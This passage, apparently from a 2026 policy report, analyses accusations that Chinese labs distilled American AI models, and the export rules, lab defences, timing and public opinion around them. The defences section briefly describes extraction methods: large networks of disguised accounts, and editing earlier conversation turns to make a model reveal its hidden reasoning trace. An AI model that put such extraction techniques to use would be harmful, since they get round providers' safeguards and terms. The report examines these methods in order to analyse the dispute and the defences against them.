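- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, and trained a smaller model to produce similar plans.

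The Alibaba paper is especially useful because the company itself says that it trained Qwen models on answers from OpenAI's models, so the claim doesn't depend on an American company's records or its attribution of accounts. The training may also have breached OpenAI's terms, though these allow some exceptions.

The review is good evidence that distillation is common in China and that companies have developed software to automate it, but it is much weaker evidence about the leading models. The university's set of 10,750 examples was tiny, the teachers in the two later papers were no longer among the most capable models, and the students were mostly small. Researchers who publish their methods also reveal little about what companies keep secret. American academics have trained models this way for years, and Lambert knows of no action against them.

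Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for the country's manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to distil American models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended the technique to their American counterparts. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

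A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for an American model's answer to a difficult question once and can then use it in training repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

### The SCSP report

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published a report on Chinese distillation. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded SCSP in 2021 to help the United States stay ahead of China in technology. SCSP also published an interactive summary called *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which it says will show "what it takes to protect the lead".

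SCSP added up the exchanges in Anthropic's February and June disclosures rather than measuring distillation itself, and it described them as allegations that nobody had independently verified. It gives the total as at least 44.8 million, but the figures it lists for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. It left out Anthropic's September disclosure, which was about four times as large.

SCSP also charted the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. It then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 was five points behind Claude Fable 5.

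The timing suggests that distillation was not the main reason the gap narrowed. The gap narrowed almost entirely before 2025, but the US agencies date the earliest campaign they describe to late 2024. It then widened during 2025, when the agencies say several Chinese companies were distilling American models. However, earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap also changes whenever an American company releases a new model. SCSP itself warns that the convergence "does not establish causation", because benchmark scores cannot show how much of it came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

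### How the American labs made copying harder

If Chinese labs depend heavily on answers from American models, their progress should slow when they lose access. American labs strengthened their defences in 2026, which began to test this.

Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts and ban the accounts together instead of one by one. It has trained classifiers to recognise distillation attempts. Changing the earlier parts of a conversation is a common way to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning trace, so newer Claude models limit how far new customers can do this. Customers who appear to be reselling access or connecting from China may have to prove their identity.

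OpenAI has tightened its defences too. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot switched to those models because OpenAI and Anthropic were blocking it. This suggests that the defences work, but also that a blocked lab can turn to providers with weaker ones. Moonshot may lose little by the change if Lambert is right that the strongest model is often not the best one to distil from.

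### The data-centre rule of 19 November

The US government made the test harder to interpret by restricting computing power at the same time. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips that they could not import, using data centres outside China. These chips were decisive for the development of Kimi K3, according to a report in *The Information* cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

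A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send American chips to a data centre abroad that provides companies from China or certain other countries with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s, or 330 newer B200s.

A lab could not train a frontier model on that many chips in a reasonable time. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them sustain 3 × 10¹⁷. Training a model like Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, or about two years on those chips. Fine-tuning the same model on 4.3 billion tokens of another model's answers takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, or two and a half hours. The rule therefore restricts pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning but hardly affects fine-tuning, the step for which American models' answers are most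 useful.

Companies adjusted quickly. Moonshot, for example, cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

### Late models

On 26 November Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, which it had planned to release that month. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai was hoping to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

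Moonshot usually takes six months between major models, but it expects to need a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Cornelißen calculates that Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027.

Moonshot's reported forecast concerns only chips, so it provides no evidence about distillation. Z.ai's delay is more informative because it began before the chip rule took effect. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, compared with 750 billion for GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released that same week. A model that large can easily run late for ordinary technical reasons, particularly at a company on the Entity List. The sources for both reports were anonymous, and people at a Chinese lab may prefer to blame Washington for a missed deadline.

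The effects of chips and distillation are also hard to separate because each can partly replace the other. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, since the American provider's chips generate the answers. A lab that loses access to those answers can have its own model attempt each problem many times and keep the successes, but that takes computing power, which became scarcer in the same month. Restricting only chips or only distillation might delay a lab by a few weeks, while restricting both could delay it much longer, and it would then make little sense to divide the delay between them.

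Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October 2026 that their lag behind the best American models, which they put at three to six months, could grow to about nine months if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International. The estimate is second-hand, and their figure for the current lag is lower than CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4. But the researchers know what went into their models and had no obvious reason to mislead one another.

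If they are right, distillation saves DeepSeek roughly three to six months. American companies have good reason to care about that, because most estimates put their lead at less than a year. But distillation would explain much less of Chinese developers' progress since 2023, since a model nine months behind the frontier would still be far more capable than R1.

Comparing the labs over the next year could provide better evidence. A lab that lost access to American models' answers but still had enough chips would show the effect of distillation more clearly than Z.ai or Moonshot can. Even Alibaba may not be such a lab, because it too has relied on chips abroad. According to The Business Times, the *New York Times* reported that another company ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

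## How framing and timing affected the reception

Nobody has measured exactly how much Chinese developers gained from unauthorised distillation. People have therefore judged the accusations partly on poor evidence, such as the accuser's choice of words, what the accuser stood to gain and what else happened that week.

### The accusations side by side

The table gives the accuser's own word for the act, where one is on record, and the product release, summit, bill, share offering or similar event closest in time. Anthropic's phrase "illicitly extract" appears in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), and the date of the Pentagon summons comes from a newsletter, *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*.

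| Date | Accuser | Accused | Word for the act | Nearest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | "Distillation" | R1's release, 9 days earlier |
| 16 April 2025 | House Select Committee | DeepSeek | "Unlawful" distillation | New limits on Nvidia's H20 chip, disclosed a day earlier |
| 4 July 2025 | HonestAGI, an anonymous author | Huawei | "Steal" | Release of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, 4 days earlier |
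| August 2025 | A former employee | Mistral | Distillation | ASML's investment in Mistral, the next month |
| Early 2026 | Mistral's chief executive | DeepSeek | Building on Mistral's design | Mistral Large 3's release, December 2025 |
| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek | "Free-ride" | Preview of DeepSeek V4, 10 weeks later |
| 23 February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | "Illicitly extract" | Pentagon summons to Anthropic, the same day |
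| 23 April 2026 | White House | Unnamed entities, mostly in China | "Steal" | House committee's approval of H.R. 8283, a day earlier; Beijing summit planned for 3 weeks later |
| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | Alibaba | Distillation | Claude Fable 5's launch, a day earlier |
| 22 July 2026 | White House | Moonshot | "Stealing" | Kimi K3's launch, 6 days earlier |
| 27 July 2026 | China's commerce ministry | Unnamed American companies | "Distilled" | Release of Kimi K3's weights, the same day |
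| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six Chinese companies | "Malicious" distillation | Trump–Xi talks planned for later that month |
| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic | Seven Chinese labs | "Misuse" | The same talks; Anthropic's share offering, 10 weeks later |
| 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | Moonshot | Breach of its terms | The same talks |

American officials have mostly used stronger words than the companies, although Anthropic also speaks of "attacks". Some journalists also used the stronger language themselves. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in July that Moonshot had "distilled" Fable. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) described distillation as a way to "essentially pirate" the model's capabilities.

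### What each description implies

If distillation is theft, the obvious remedies are damages, prosecution and sanctions against the companies responsible. Calling it theft also suits an administration that wants to keep open-weight models available. As Axios points out, officials treat small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but call it theft when a company distils on an industrial scale through false accounts. They can therefore threaten Moonshot without restricting the models that American businesses use. However, no court has ruled that distillation is theft.

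People who describe distillation as a security threat do not need such a ruling. Besides the Entity List and emergency sanctions, Just Security proposes using two government lists of companies tied to China's military, one that bars Americans from investing in the companies and another that limits their business with the Pentagon. Companies are listed because of whom they serve, so these measures could reach a Chinese developer that had never queried Claude.

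The security argument can also hurt the accuser. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* count of the words that Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives published that year. About 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Critics said such warnings helped bring about the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. The count does not show that the warnings caused the restrictions.

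A breach of contract is a private matter, in which the provider can close the account or sue for its losses and the government has no special role. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to this view in July when he told Axios that distillation was "definitely a technical issue" rather than a policy problem. Those who call distillation normal practice see nothing to remedy, though using false accounts and stolen payment cards is not a normal part of training a model.

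Chinese officials describe the accusations as an offence in themselves because they see them as an attempt to suppress a rival. On this view, the remedy would be for Washington to drop its restrictions or for Beijing to retaliate. Some Americans make a similar argument. In January 2025, when David Sacks was President Trump's AI adviser, he claimed there was "substantial evidence" of distillation by DeepSeek. In July 2026, after leaving that post, he wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Both statements can be true, because a company that rivals have copied may also want the government to remove those rivals.

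Two witnesses at the House Select Committee's hearing of 16 April 2026 described distillation differently. Yusuf Mahmood discussed it under the heading "Creating Imitation Models Through Distillation Attacks", as one of several "aggressive methods to steal and subvert American AI", and urged the government to act pre-emptively. Kyle Chan presented it as another way for Chinese labs to improve their models "in the face of compute constraints". He discussed it just after quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely.

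Chan did not dispute that the campaigns had happened, and he mentioned Anthropic's report on them. But he described distillation as one of several ways to cope with a shortage of chips. If he is right, a policy that stops a lab from distilling will lead it to put more effort into the others.

American officials have also disagreed about how alarming distillation is. On 8 September, the day the agencies issued their advisory warning of "aggressive, malicious" campaigns, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited distillation to reassure an audience in Dallas. The Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", he said, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday.

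### What the timing can show

Critics often infer a motive from an accusation's date. Anthropic published its February disclosure on the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned the company in a dispute over the military's use of Claude. *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that people in China took the disclosure as hypocritical politicking. But linking 24,000 accounts to three labs takes far longer than a day, so the summons could at most have affected when Anthropic published.

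Anyone who looks for a suggestive date will usually find one. Suppose that N notable events a year fall at random. The chance that at least one of them falls within a week of a given accusation, before or after, is

P = 1 − exp(−15N/365)

With 12 random events a year, the chance that an accusation falls within a week of one is 39%. With 20 it is 56%, and with 40 it is 81%. Seven of the 12 exactly dated accusations in the table fell within a week of the event listed, about as many as 20 random events a year would produce. The real number of events is surely higher. In April 2026 alone, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta presented new models and House members introduced H.R. 8283. The definition of an event is also loose, since the seven include a Pentagon summons and a change to chip rules.

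Summits are rarer than product releases, so they make a better test. The three-week periods before the two planned meetings between Trump and Xi together cover about 12% of the year. The White House and the security agencies made three main accusations in 2026, and two of them fell in those periods. The probability of two or more doing so by chance is about 4%. That figure is too low because the three-week window was chosen after the dates were known, but the pattern deserves more attention than the coincidences with product releases. It does not establish why officials acted then. They may have wanted leverage in the talks or a chance to speak before a deal made it awkward, and some may have hoped to spoil the meeting.

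An accusation is hardly suspicious just because it follows the accused company's product launch. Kratsios could not have said that Moonshot used Fable to build K3 until K3 existed, and a launch gives both honest and dishonest accusers a reason to speak.

The timing of an accusation is more telling when it falls close to an event in the accuser's own business, but it can still be ambiguous. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it wrote to two senators about Alibaba. The letter also came only five days after the end of the period for which Anthropic had counted Alibaba's exchanges, which is consistent with prompt reporting.

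A company about to sell shares also has reason to keep quiet about distillation, since investors may conclude that rivals can copy its product. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that a student model may approach its teacher's benchmark scores without learning to recover from mistakes, and that investors mostly see the benchmarks. An accusation could therefore make Anthropic's lead look less secure than it is.

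### The withheld DeepSeek listing

Better evidence of a political motive would come from people who took part in a decision, or from a case where the politics changed but the facts about the accused company did not. The withheld DeepSeek listing provides some evidence of both kinds.

On 16 June 2026 Reuters reported that a committee of officials from several departments had approved more than 100 companies for the Entity List in 2025, among them DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The Commerce Department had not added them because the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Global Times' account of the Reuters story, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Collins's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (2026) connects the delay with Trump's meeting with Xi.

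The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) relays further details from Reuters. One source said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. The department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than ten years.

The sources are anonymous, but anyone can check the gap in the list. Together, this evidence makes a good case that diplomacy delayed the penalty. It does not show that officials invented an accusation of distillation or chose when to make it, and the committee had approved penalizing the companies as national security risks, not for distillation.

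Washington's restraint did little to change how Beijing described American policy. Global Times quoted experts who called the reported delay "a positive signal" for relations, but on the same day foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian, when asked about it, urged the United States to stop politicising and "weaponizing" trade and technology.

Proof of a self-interested motive would not make an accusation false. The authors who sued Anthropic wanted money, and Anthropic's own records showed that it had downloaded pirated books. xAI wanted to stop a competitor, and its suit failed because it could not describe any misconduct by OpenAI itself. Both accusers had something to gain, but their evidence differed. If a company would make an accusation whether or not it was true, the public learns nothing from the accusation alone, and only the company's records can settle the matter.

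### Accusations within one country

Two disputes between companies of the same nationality show what happens when the rivalry between governments is absent.

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter open-weight model. Four days later HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The anonymous author compared numerical patterns in the two models' attention parameters and found a correlation of 0.927. Huawei's code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost.

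Huawei's research laboratory, Noah's Ark Lab, replied the next day. It denied continuing the training of another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It also said it had followed the usual rules when using other developers' open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Using that code would account for the copyright notice. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site where HonestAGI had posted it, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

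HonestAGI accused Huawei of reusing the parameters of Alibaba's model, which is different from distillation. A correlation of 0.927 supports that accusation only if independently trained models score much lower. Outsiders could test this because both companies had published their weights. Alibaba's licence allowed others to build on its model, so the main harm would have been to Huawei's reputation. Huawei had presented Pangu as the first large model built entirely on its own Ascend chips.

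In the American example, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI on 30 April 2026, a week after the White House memo. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk said that AI companies generally did this to each other. Asked whether that meant yes, he answered "Partly". TechRound, citing Reuters, reports that he later called it "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI".

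Several news organisations reported the exchange, so there is little doubt that Musk said it. It is less clear what he admitted, because validating a model could mean testing it rather than training it, and he named no models, dates or quantities. Still, he made the statement under oath as head of the company, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from training competing models on its answers. *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* notes that people in the industry had long assumed that American labs distilled one another's models.

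No American official appears to have called xAI's conduct theft or proposed a penalty for it. The agencies' September advisory instead listed xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies had distilled. The Chinese government does not appear to have intervened in the Pangu dispute either.

Coverage of Musk's admission was also milder than coverage of the accusations against China. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called the conduct an "apparent shortcut" and noted that the United States had accused China of industrial espionage "for this very practice". Defense One headlined its report on the September advisory "China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets". But journalists also used words such as "copied" and "plagiarism" about Pangu, so the harsher vocabulary is not reserved for foreigners.

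Nationality is probably one of several reasons for the difference in the official response. American agencies accuse the Chinese companies of using disguised accounts on a huge scale, and nobody has accused xAI of that. OpenAI can also sue xAI in an American court and collect damages, so it needs less help from the government.

### Experiments and polls

No published study appears to have tested how people react to an accusation of distillation. Such a study could show everyone the same evidence and vary only the accused company's nationality or the word used for the act. The closest experiments are about the rivalry more generally.

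In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese, but everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It argued against each person's view on either government surveillance or social media. Before the debate, participants who thought the chatbot was Chinese had less trust in its intentions, but no less in its competence. Both groups changed their minds by about the same amount. A chatbot's supposed nationality may therefore affect how much people trust its intentions without affecting how much its arguments persuade them. But debating a chatbot is very different from judging a company accused of theft.

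GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which predates ChatGPT, tested how Americans responded to messages about an arms race. Some respondents read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or an appeal to common humanity. The messages mostly had little effect, but the warning of war with a quotation from Musk reduced support for military investment in AI by 27%. The researchers told all respondents, including those who read none of these messages, that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the idea of a race itself.

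Many Americans think China leads in AI, although American models are ahead on the main benchmarks. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June, before Kimi K3 appeared. Thirty-six per cent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called them equal and 33% were unsure. Officials who say that China caught up by copying may be addressing an audience that already thinks China is ahead.

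The same poll found that 43% considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Another 34% called it somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a stronger result in its title, and the difference may come partly from how pollsters word the question and group the answers.

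Results also change when pollsters mention a trade-off. In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter AI rules even if China took the lead, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Yet in the firm's March 2025 poll, a majority supported slowing China's AI development.

Advocacy groups commissioned some of the other polls. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports 60% to 66% support for three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a poll, paid for by a campaign of musicians, actors and writers, in which protecting copyright was more popular than leading China in technology. None of these polls included a question on whether distillation is theft.

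### Press coverage and the idea of a race

Studies of the press suggest that outlets emphasise different aspects of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a comparison of the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* which found that left-leaning papers wrote more about fairness and inequality, while centre-right sources wrote more about competition and national leadership. A study of Chinese state-aligned media found national pride and optimism throughout and almost no discussion of risk. American and Chinese readers may therefore see the same accusation alongside very different coverage of AI.

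It is harder to establish whether coverage changes opinion. *Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China* (2020) compares 267,907 *New York Times* articles on China with American opinion of the country. The paper describes its analysis as not causal, and newspapers also respond to what their readers want.

American companies promoted the idea of a race with China before most of the distillation accusations. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies then used the race to argue against regulation. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government that the Chinese Communist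 Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. His argument concerns superintelligence, and Chinese developers plainly do compete with American ones for customers. But the argument helps explain why officials in Washington were ready to treat a dispute over terms of service as a matter of national security.

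### Lessons from economic-espionage cases

American courts have heard many accusations of technology theft for China's benefit, and several researchers have studied the outcomes. The cases fall under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which prosecutors used against Linwei Ding. The Justice Department made a particular effort to pursue such cases under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and ended after complaints of bias.

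*Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* examined a random sample of 136 cases with 187 defendants, from 1997 to 2015. The Chinese share of defendants rose from 17% to 52% after 2009, and Chinese and other Asian defendants were "twice as likely to be innocent" as others. A later study, *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021), covered 190 cases with 276 defendants. The Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation that sponsored the later study, said that as many as one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been falsely accused. It also said that the Justice Department was much more likely to publicise a case if the defendant had an Asian name (Committee of 100, 2021).

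*Red Scare?* used a different test on cases from 1996 to June 2021. If prosecutors demand equally strong evidence against everyone, cases against different groups should succeed about equally often. The study found that defendants with Chinese names were acquitted or had their cases dismissed more often, and were convicted on fewer counts. This suggests that prosecutors had charged them on weaker evidence.

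In *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, James Mulvenon disputes Kim's methods and argues that nationality rather than ethnicity explains the pattern. The studies do not independently confirm one another because they draw on many of the same court records. A dismissal does not prove innocence, since prosecutors sometimes drop a case to avoid revealing secrets.

Public accusations of spying have often gone further than the charges or the verdict. Rowe's law review article on professors whom the authorities had treated as spies found that prosecutors had charged none of them with economic espionage. An FBI official said that Ding had stolen secrets for China's government, but a judge later acquitted him of that offence. Researchers can estimate how often such accusations fail because courts keep records of acquittals and dismissals. They can't make a similar estimate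 for accusations of distillation until a court or an independent auditor has examined some of them.
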